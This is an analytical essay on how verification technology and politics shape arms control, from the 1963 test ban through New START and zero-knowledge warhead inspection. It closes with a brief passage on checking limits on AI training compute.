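In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors. Missing information explains that omission very well. It's less clear that a Soviet offer of seven inspections would have produced a full ban, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026), the United States carried out 1,054 tests by 1992 and the Soviet Union 715. Most took place underground after 1963.

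### A legal test that looked illegal

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Rombach writes that mutual distrust and allegations of cheating kept the treaty out of force until 1990, and that each side ran about 300 more tests in the meantime.

Part of the quarrel was about geology. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion, *Y* kilotons, from its magnitude *m* with a formula of the form

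*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*.

For hard rock at the Nevada test site, *a* is about 3.92 and *b* about 0.81. For the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, the figures are about 4.45 and 0.75, because the deep rock there is colder and weakens the waves less. A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan therefore has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get more than 450 kilotons, three times the legal limit. American analysts corrected for the difference but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In the early 1980s, several seismologists argued publicly that the Soviet Union was probably complying, while the Reagan administration kept reporting likely violations. In *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles from the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, Michael Krepon describes the treaty as stuck in the Senate over claims of Soviet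 cheating.

To settle the correction, someone had to measure a Soviet explosion from close by. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the test site. In 1988 the two governments held a Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada with their own equipment, and a month later Americans measured one in Kazakhstan. In 1990 the governments signed a new agreement on monitoring, and the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none.

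This is the best evidence that information can unblock a treaty. Both sides had a real technical question, somebody answered it, and the objection lost its force. But seismometers had existed since the nineteenth century, and Mikhail Gorbachev had only recently chosen to let foreigners bring them into the Soviet Union.

### The ban that detects tests but is not in force

Negotiations for a ban on all nuclear tests began in Geneva in January 1994, after the UN General Assembly unanimously asked for them. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that the talks ended in August 1996 without the consensus the rules required. India refused to agree, partly because the nuclear powers would not commit to a date for disarming. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

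The treaty provides for 337 monitoring facilities: 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that listen to the oceans, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the air, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles or gases, and 16 laboratories. By February 2026 the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, had certified 307 of them, or 91%, according to its head, Floyd (2026). In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview with Floyd for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, Chernenko reports that the network was designed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth and can now detect 500 tonnes, about one-thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Floyd expects further improvement but says that the sensors will never detect explosions with yields near zero.

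Floyd had been less careful on 30 October 2025, when he declared in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2025) that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". By his own later figures, that is true only of tests above about 500 tonnes, except where coverage is unusually good. In theory, a tester who achieved full decoupling, by muffling the explosion in a hard-rock cavity, could make 10 to 20 kilotons register as 500 tonnes. But even 10 kilotons would need a cavity more than 100 metres across, and nobody has fully decoupled an explosion near that size.

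North Korea's six nuclear tests have been the network's real trials. It detected all of them, including the smallest, in 2006, as Rudaw notes. A station in northern Canada also picked up xenon from that test about two weeks later. No station found xenon after the second test, in 2009, although the seismic signal was stronger. This is a good record for the seismometers but a limited trial of the whole system, since North Korea announced every test. It wanted others to know that it had the bomb, so it had no reason to muffle the signal, and certain detection did not deter it. The network also enabled Floyd to reject claims on social media that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 were secret tests.

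The treaty has still not entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have not ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine as the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran.

The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Approval needed a two-thirds majority. Rombach gives two of the main objections: the United States might need tests to keep its arsenal safe and reliable, and it could not be sure of detecting Russian or Chinese cheating. Both objections have since weakened. American laboratories now study ageing warheads with supercomputers, lasers and small experiments that produce no self-sustaining chain reaction, and the monitoring network has gone from a plan to a nearly finished system. Yet the Senate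 has not voted again, which suggests that these objections were not the only obstacle.

Some senators may have meant what they said. The United States holds that the treaty bans any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and no distant sensor can verify a limit of zero. A senator who fears a 50-ton Chinese test has no reason to be satisfied with a detection threshold of 500 tons. In the 1980s Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, had offered the looser standard of detecting any militarily important violation early enough to respond. How good the instruments must be depends on which standard a government chooses, and the treaty's opponents can always choose the stricter one.

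Russia kept the monitoring separate from the politics even more clearly. In November 2023 it withdrew its ratification of the treaty to put itself on the same footing as the United States. A month later it finished the last of the 32 monitoring facilities on its territory, and Chernenko quotes Floyd as saying that Russia runs them and sends the data to Vienna. China has also signed the treaty, but *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that China has restricted the flow of data from its stations.

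### Two tremors in June 2020

On 30 October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told a disarmament conference that China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. China called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests.

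Floyd says that the network detected two very small events that morning, twelve seconds apart and both far below 500 tonnes, and that nobody could judge their cause from this data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found compressional waves that were strong relative to the shear waves, as an explosion would produce. It added that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

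Rombach finds the charge more convincing. American officials estimate that the signal matched 10 tons of TNT, which would mean an actual explosion of at least 200 to 400 tons if China had muffled it in a rock cavity. Rombach thinks the second tremor was the cavity's roof collapsing. But the two positions Floyd gives are about 60 kilometres apart, so either the location errors are very large, which is quite possible with such faint signals, or the second tremor did not come from the same cavity. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), adds that nobody has announced any radioactive traces, and finds it unclear why Washington is so confident. The United States may have secret evidence, but the public evidence is consistent with a muffled test and doesn't establish that one took place.

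A test of a few hundred tons would matter more to China than to its rivals. China had carried out only 45 tests by 1996, and Liang cites the National Academies' view that tests between 100 and 1,000 tons can help improve warhead designs.

In this case information is missing, and the lack of an agreement is preventing countries from collecting it. The treaty would let members ask for an explanation and then, if the governing body agreed, send inspectors to look for a cavity or for traces of xenon. But members get these powers only when the treaty enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

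Voluntary visits could supply some of the missing information. China and Russia declined an earlier American invitation to send observers to the Nevada site. According to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, which carried a CNN report in October 2026, Chinese officials have since raised the idea of mutual visits themselves, though sceptics suspect that they only wanted a friendly mood before a summit. The United States has also set off a 16-ton chemical explosion underground in Nevada to practise detecting muffled tests, and is drafting a proposal for confirming that no small tests are being hidden at test sites. No American nuclear test is known to have taken place since Trump's announcement, but the mood is still poor. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) summarises an interview in which a Russian envoy said that it would be too optimistic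 to rule out a return to testing.

### What inspectors could and could not save

Missile treaties allow a different comparison, because two of them gave inspectors the access that test-ban negotiators never got.

| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each |
| Short-notice inspections | 20 a year at first, later 15, then 10 | Up to 18 a year |
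| Permanent presence | Inspectors outside one missile plant in each country | None |
| Inspections took place | 1988 to 2001 | 2011 to 2020 |
| Treaty ended | 2019 | February 2026 |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one would prove a breach. Inspectors watched the banned missiles being destroyed and checked that bases had closed. The Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk was harder to check because it still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. The Americans kept a team at the gate and X-rayed some of the containers that came out.

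Under New START, inspectors had to count the warheads on missiles. They chose a base at short notice, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to look at. The hosts opened its nose, with a cover hiding the design of the warheads, and the inspectors counted the shapes under the cover. They could also use a radiation detector to check that an object the hosts called non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. The United States and Russia exchanged lists of their forces twice a year.

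Neither set of inspections failed for technical reasons. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001 because the treaty provided for only thirteen years of them. Russia developed its banned missile later. Inspectors might not have caught it, since they visited only declared sites, but the United States found it by other means and publicly accused Russia in 2014. For the next five years, the United States had no way to make Russia give the missile up.

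New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the treaty, blaming Western support for Kyiv. The treaty permitted one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents had used in 2021. IBTimes UK's *US Accuses China of Cheating on Nuclear Test Ban* reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. President Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments never made a formal agreement.

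The United States has also left agreements that its partners were keeping. In *No Losers*, Perkovich cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran was under unusually close inspection at the time, so doubt about its compliance with the deal's limits does not explain the US withdrawal. Perkovich blames domestic politics that punish compromise, and the difficulty of defining a fair balance when there are new weapons and several states are rivals at once.

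In another of his examples, evidence took years to have an effect. The Soviet Union broke the missile-defence treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found it in 1983, and for years Soviet officials insisted it was for tracking spacecraft. In 1989, under Gorbachev, they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The photographs had not persuaded the earlier leadership, but they had made the radar an obstacle to the better relations Gorbachev wanted.

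### Doubt as an opening

The Soviet Union let in foreign seismometers and admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation only under Gorbachev, which suggests that changes inside a country matter a great deal. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) offers a theory of how they matter. She collected about 225 arms control agreements made since 1713, a kind of total that Dodge's list of failures lacked. She combines statistics on them with case studies that include the Cold War rivals, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt.

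Her main claim is that uncertainty about a rival can help states reach a formal agreement. A state that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in one, and a state that is sure of its rival's good faith may not need one. A new leader, a lost election or unrest makes observers less certain of either view. States that had relied on informal restraint then start to hedge by putting it in writing, with light checks such as exchanges of reports. States that had expected cheating may now risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

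Vaynman's example of the second path is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued about how much verification to demand because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Advisers in Moscow had been puzzling over Reagan's weakness after the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. She thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

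A small model, with invented numbers, shows how this bears on technology. Let an agreement that both sides honour be worth 4 to a state, and no agreement 0. If the rival secretly cheats, the state loses 6. Monitoring catches the cheating early and cuts that loss to 1, but it also costs 1 in money and exposed secrets. If *q* is the chance that the rival will cheat, then:

- an agreement without monitoring is worth 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 4 − 10*q*
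- an agreement with monitoring is worth 4(1 − *q*) − *q* − 1 = 3 − 5*q*

| Chance of cheating | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.5 | Agreement without monitoring |
| 50% | −1.0 | 0.5 | Agreement with monitoring |
| 90% | −5.0 | −1.5 | No agreement |

Suppose engineers find a way to monitor at no cost. A monitored agreement is then worth 4 − 5*q*, and the highest chance of cheating that a state can accept rises from 60% to 80%. A state whose estimate lies between those figures now accepts an agreement it would have refused. A state that puts the chance at 90% still refuses. Better detection would change its decision only by further reducing the damage from cheating or by making the rival less likely to cheat.

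A change of leader can alter a state's aims as well as its rivals' guesses about them, which complicates Vaynman's argument. Gorbachev did want to reduce the arms competition, and a government that had simply concluded he was sincere would also have signed. Vaynman answers that governments usually can't tell at the time whether a leader is sincere, and the quarrel in Miami supports her. Her theory is also about how agreements begin, but the same kind of upheaval can end them, as it did when a new American president left the deal with Iran. Nor does the theory cover every agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in power for more than two years when they agreed on the 1963 treaty, after a nuclear crisis had frightened them.

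### Tools first, or political will?

Some monitoring tools existed long before governments wanted to use them. From about 1960 the United States paid for research into distinguishing nuclear tests from earthquakes, and it supplied standard seismographs to more than a hundred stations around the world. In 1976, two decades before the comprehensive test ban, a disarmament committee in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide exchange of seismic data. Its members ran large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. When governments negotiated the treaty, they based the seismic part of its monitoring network largely on this work.

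That preparation mattered because political openings are short and monitoring systems take a long time to build. The comprehensive ban took under three years to negotiate, but its monitoring network is still unfinished after thirty. If negotiators in 1994 had known only what was known in 1958, they would probably have spent those years arguing about what a seismograph could detect. The scientific group had already had much of that argument, in meetings that American and Soviet experts kept attending in the early 1980s, when relations between their governments were poor.

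Early work also has a drawback, because a government that doesn't want an agreement can ask for more research first, and the standard that monitoring must meet can keep rising. The Reagan administration refused to negotiate a full test ban until better monitoring was in place for the 150-kiloton limit. In 1958 the argument was about detecting tests of 5 kilotons, and today it is about detecting tests of a few hundred tons or less. As a War on the Rocks article about possible limits on AI puts it, verification cannot create an interest in restraint that the parties don't have.

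On-site inspection under the test ban is the clearest example of a tool that can't be used until governments make a decision. In late 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, gathered in Namibia for a field exercise. Chernenko describes how one team played the inspectors and another played the state under suspicion, while the organisers planted evidence of a fictional test. Inspectors can't carry out a real inspection anywhere until the nine remaining states ratify the treaty.

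## Does checking compliance give away too many secrets?

Soviet negotiators opposed compulsory test-ban inspections because they expected the inspectors to spy, though Americans often suspected the Soviets of wanting to cheat. Even a state that keeps its promises may want to keep inspectors out, since an inspector counting missiles can also learn where the air defences are weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limiting arms.

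Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals who could foresee how an arms race would end could agree on that outcome in advance and save the money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they rarely do, because a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman therefore examine how this openness could harm the state that allows it.

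### A deal without inspectors

In their model, one state (call it the monitor) wants to keep a rival from arming. At peace, the two divide something worth 1 in every period. Under a deal, the monitor gives its rival a better share, and the rival doesn't arm. If the monitor relies only on spies and national technical means, a deal is possible exactly when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*)

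where

- δ is how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now
- λ is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- *k* is what an attempt costs the rival
- *W* is what conflict is worth to the rival once it has the new weapons
- *V* is what the rival gets if the deal collapses before it has them
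- *S* is what the two states together gain by keeping the deal instead of letting it collapse.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the monitor can take away as punishment, multiplied by the chance that it discovers the cheating. The monitor discovers the cheating if the rival finishes the weapons, because the rival will then want to use them as a threat, or if the monitor detects an unfinished attempt.

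Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.1 and *k* is 0.05. Permanent peace is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 to the two states together. Conflict, which in this model can mean a war or an arms race, is worth 13 to the monitor and 6 to its rival, or 14 to the rival once it has armed. With these numbers the monitor would rather start a conflict than watch its rival arm, so a collapsed deal means conflict. *V* is therefore 6, *S* is 20 − 13 − 6 = 1, and *W* − *V* is 8. The condition becomes

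0.95(0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ −0.05 + 0.095 × 8 = 0.71,

which means τ ≥ 0.72. The monitor must detect about 72% of unfinished attempts in each period.

The required detection rate depends heavily on how destructive a conflict would be. If conflict were worth 11 to the monitor instead of 13, *S* would be 3 and the rate would fall to about 17%, so two states with a lot to lose from conflict can manage with fairly poor monitoring.

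### How openness can break a deal

Now suppose that the monitor's satellites and spies catch only 40% of attempts, but inspectors would raise this to 80%. The first condition still applies, with the higher detection rate and with *S* and *V* adjusted for anything else the inspectors reveal. A deal with inspectors must also satisfy

1 + δ*W*ₒ − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where *W*ₒ is what conflict is worth to the monitor once its rival has let the inspectors in, and *V* is again 6. With the numbers above, this is 7.41 + 0.95*W*ₒ ≤ 20, so *W*ₒ can be at most about 13.25.

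The limit exists because the rival can always expel the inspectors and start arming. That option is worth about 6.75 to the rival, so a deal has to give it at least that much, which leaves at most 13.25 of the 20 for the monitor. If the inspectors have learned enough to make a war worth more than 13.25 to the monitor, no division of the 20 satisfies both sides. In this example, inspections that raised the value of a war to the monitor from 13 to 13.5, an increase of less than 4%, would make a deal impossible.

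Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors learned only whether the rival was arming. This assumes that a period is short, so the rival cannot get far before the monitor reacts. If λ were 15% instead of 10%, the temptation would be 1.09 and the largest possible punishment 0.95, so even perfect detection would not be enough to deter cheating. Where a state could finish a decisive weapon very quickly, the temptation to cheat could therefore prevent a deal even if inspections gave away no secrets.

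### Saddam Hussein's palaces

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. The United Nations had ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that it no longer had any and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though Saddam Hussein planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet he had obstructed inspectors for years. The United States could not tell from outside whether Iraq had disarmed, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected.

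The inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the Office protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to his security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

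Coe and Vaynman reject the usual explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. They follow the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and plenty against it. If it were true, Saddam would still have been keeping his weakness secret, but from Iran rather than from the governments that sent the inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman go too far in claiming that there would have been no war without the trade-off. Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, and the inspectors searched a palace in December. The United States invaded in March 2003 without waiting for them to finish.

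### Britain's empty cupboard

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards. The British Admiralty was confident, somewhat optimistically, that it would notice any large breach. Under a later agreement with Britain, Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons but built it nearly a fifth heavier, and British naval intelligence largely accepted the declared figure.

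Armies and air forces were much harder to watch. A trained conscript looks like any other civilian, and a factory that makes airliners can switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, and both France and Britain believed that close Allied supervision had worked in Germany after the First World War. But Britain refused to accept inspectors. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth. American officials similarly worried that inspections would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

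The American worry fits the model well, because Japan could have used what it learned against the United States in a war. The British worry fits less well, because ministers feared losing a friendly government's confidence. Coe and Vaynman also checked whether states had simply chosen to limit offensive weapons and not defensive ones. They found that governments had discussed this distinction but could not agree on which weapons were offensive and which were defensive.

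### Cold War inspections

In a 1951 estimate, the CIA concluded that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide anything but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The Soviet Union described the same problem in a 1959 proposal to the United Nations, and suggested making inspection more intrusive as disarmament progressed.

Coe and Vaynman compare the failed missile freeze of 1964 with the SALT agreement of 1972. They attribute the change to better satellites, though Vaynman and Volpe later attributed it to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. American satellites could reliably see silos but not the missiles inside, so negotiators limited silos and submarine launchers rather than the missiles themselves. However, American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, so they were already in use during the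 first negotiation and improved before the second. Coe and Vaynman also note that the Soviet Union had another reason to refuse the 1964 freeze, which would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States.

The negotiations on intermediate-range missiles are better evidence. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. Once Soviet leaders began to accept intrusive inspections, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors might enter factories that worked on stealth technology and radar. They nicknamed the American proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit even a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA advised giving up on-site inspections altogether.

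Engineers helped find a way to check missiles leaving Votkinsk without opening their containers. The permitted missile's second stage differed in size from the banned one's, so inspectors could tell the two apart with the X-ray scanner at the gate. Soviet officials still complained later that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

Politics seems to have mattered more on the Soviet side. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in August 1986, the head of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions in Europe. The civilian leaders overruled him. They had come to believe that the army was hiding incompetence, and that exposing it would embarrass generals but not help the Americans win a war. Coe and Vaynman take this to mean that the leaders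 now judged the trade-off to be mild. Alternatively, Gorbachev may simply have wanted an agreement and more control over his own army.

That difficulty affects much of the case evidence. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mainly from what officials said, and they already knew how each negotiation had ended. Officials who dislike a treaty can use secrecy as an excuse. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse, which would give it "the moral high ground". Internal documents are more reliable than public proposals, but far fewer are available from the Soviet side. According to Coe and Vaynman, the three arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the share that the trade-off caused could be much smaller.

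### A machine that shows only pass or fail

A neutral inspector could ease the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. But after the CIA placed people in the inspection teams in Iraq, a government could reasonably doubt that any inspector was neutral. Better satellites could reduce the need for inspectors, though they may also reveal more targets. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes later work by Vaynman on whether AI, very small satellites and other new tools involve the same trade-off.

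Engineers working on nuclear disarmament have tried to build a machine that could act as the neutral inspector. Past treaties have limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easy to count. A treaty covering the storage or dismantling of warheads would need a way to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead. Radiation measurements can confirm this, but they also reveal the warhead's design, which could help a rival or a country that wants its first bomb.

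An information barrier sits between the radiation detector and the inspector. A computer analyses the measurements, and the inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the barrier is meant to raise τ without raising *W*ₒ.

The host, the state that owns the warhead, must be sure that the machine leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that its green light is genuine. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that an inspector could use the machine to steal secret data, while the host could alter it so that a harmless object passes as a warhead. The host will have plenty of opportunity to do this because it will usually keep the machine between inspections.

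The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such machines from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, so that the agency could check plutonium from weapons without learning how the weapons worked. According to *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, the tests confirmed only that an object contained plutonium, that the plutonium had at least a minimum mass, and that its mix of isotopes was within set limits. The experts concluded that such inspections were technically feasible and drafted much of a legal agreement, but neither government submitted any material under it.

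From 2007 Britain and Norway studied whether a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country was dismantling a warhead. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power and the British the inspectors. They also designed an information barrier together. They found that inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could follow a mock warhead through dismantlement without learning secrets, but they didn't fully solve the problem of trusting a machine that the host had kept.

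Another weakness of tests like those of the Trilateral Initiative is that the host knows exactly what will pass. If the minimum is two kilograms of plutonium and a real warhead contains four, the host can keep half the plutonium and still pass. Comparing each object with a genuine warhead would prevent this but would require even more sensitive measurements.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

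In 2012, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, who worked on nuclear technology at Princeton, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak presented a way to make the comparison without recording anything secret. They published a more developed version in *Nature* in 2014. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

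An example with marbles shows how someone can prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a secret number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets. If these buckets still match, the bags must have matched too, and Bob hasn't learned how many marbles were in the bags because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, she would have escaped detection only if Bob happened to leave that pair uncounted, a chance of one in ten.

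In the warhead version, detectors replace the buckets and neutrons replace the marbles. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny superheated droplets. When an energetic neutron hits a droplet, it can turn the droplet into a visible bubble, which stays until someone compresses the gel. The detector has no electronics for either side to tamper with. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out a procedure that works roughly as follows:

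1. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles that the neutron beam should produce in a detector with nothing in the way, for example 1,200.
2. The inspector chooses a reference warhead, ideally one from a missile already in service.
3. In private, the host measures how many neutrons get through a warhead of this type and preloads each detector with the difference. If a detector would record 500 bubbles behind the warhead, the host gives it 700 in advance.
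4. The inspector chooses the angle and energy of the beam, and decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
5. The host exposes both objects to the beam while each side checks the dose with its own instrument.
6. The two sides count the bubbles. Afterwards the inspector can have some detectors reset and tested to make sure that they work.

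If the object is genuine, every detector should show about 1,200 bubbles, with a random variation of about 35 (the square root of 1,200). The inspector could have written down similar numbers without attending, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead from them. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 600 bubbles where a real warhead would make 500, that detector shows about 1,300. This is 100 more than the agreed number, or nearly three times the usual variation.

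A host could prepare one set of detectors to match a fake warhead, but the inspector has an even chance of putting that set behind the real one, where it would give the wrong total. If the host cheats this way in every round, its chance of going undetected is one in two after one round and one in 32 after five. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95%.

With *n* objects, including the reference, and a chance β that a mismatch passes unnoticed, Philippe and colleagues put the host's chance of escaping in one round at no more than

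1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*).

For ten objects and a β of 0.1, a cheating host has a 19% chance of going undetected. Repeating the test would cut this to about 4%. A cheating host also risks revealing part of the design through the pattern that a failed test leaves in the bubbles.

### From simulations to metal cubes

In the 2012 simulations, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Philippe and colleagues then tried the 2014 version in a laboratory at Princeton, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They arranged the cubes in a pattern, covered them and measured them with a row of seven detectors. For each arrangement they added up the bubbles from ten exposures, which came to about 1,200 per detector.

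| Arrangement of the cubes | Chance that random variation alone would produce a difference at least this large |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The replaced cube shows why the two sides would have to negotiate a pass mark. If they reject an object only when the chance is below 1%, this fake passes. A 5% limit would catch it but also reject about one genuine object in 20. A longer exposure would help, since four times as many bubbles would double the size of a real difference relative to the random variation.

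Philippe told Physics World that this was the first experimental demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof. The test was much simpler than a real inspection, since the team used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. In 2018, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a related method, which can distinguish isotopes, on warhead stand-ins made partly of uranium.

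Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. They thought the inspector's last-minute choice was a valuable idea for any kind of warhead inspection. Their main concern was the reference warhead, because the test shows only that objects are alike. A set of identical empty containers would pass, so someone has to establish that the reference is genuine and guard it between inspections. Princeton University describes an alternative in which inspectors add to the test several warheads they choose from deployed missiles. Some of these must be real, so if all the objects match, all are real.

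Marleau and colleagues also found that secrets could leak by accident. If the host places an honest warhead slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges appear in the results. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the preloaded pattern, which is in effect a negative image of the warhead. Each warhead measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, so repeating a test until everyone is satisfied would be much slower than on a computer. With a 1% false alarm rate, inspectors who tested 100 genuine warheads once each would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and both governments would have to stay calm while the inspectors repeated the test.

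### Why no treaty uses these tools

Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that arms negotiations had not addressed how to check warheads, partly because checks might expose classified information. If so, a reliable zero-knowledge test would remove one obstacle. But the existing treaties did not need one, because they limited missiles and bombers or counted the warheads on them. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that their next treaty should cover the destruction of warheads, but their governments never concluded it. In 2012 Glaser and colleagues hoped to have their method ready for the next round of negotiations. New START has since expired without a replacement.

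The Trilateral Initiative suggests that better tools would not have been enough. By 2002 it had workable methods and much of a legal text, but the United States and Russia did not use them. Nobody is known to have tried the zero-knowledge test on a real warhead during an inspection, and unfinished technology is a better explanation in that case.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for the records that would accompany such inspections. The prototype tracks warheads using cryptographic commitments, which hide a state's entries but let others detect any later change. Zero-knowledge proofs, which also appear in proposals for checking AI chips, then let the state show that its records comply with a treaty without revealing them. So far the system has run only in simulations. It also cannot establish that an entry matches a real object, so inspectors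 would still need a physical test.

Neither the physical test nor the records can find a warhead the host never declared. To look for one, inspectors would have to search bunkers and military bases, where they could learn much more than whether a warhead was there, as inspectors could in Saddam's palaces.

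## Can limits on AI be checked by technical means?

Inspectors looking for a hidden warhead know what one looks like, but a computer used to break an AI agreement looks exactly like one used in compliance with it. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the computers had been used for as well as where they were.

War on the Rocks gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China that neither will carry out an AI training run above a set amount of compute unless it declares the run in advance and lets the other side monitor it. The rule would give each country warning of what the other is building without stopping either from building it. Both might want this, unless one expects a small lead to become permanent and so has little reason to give warning. David Sacks's objection, that the United States could not check a Chinese promise, applies to this rule as much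 as to a pause.

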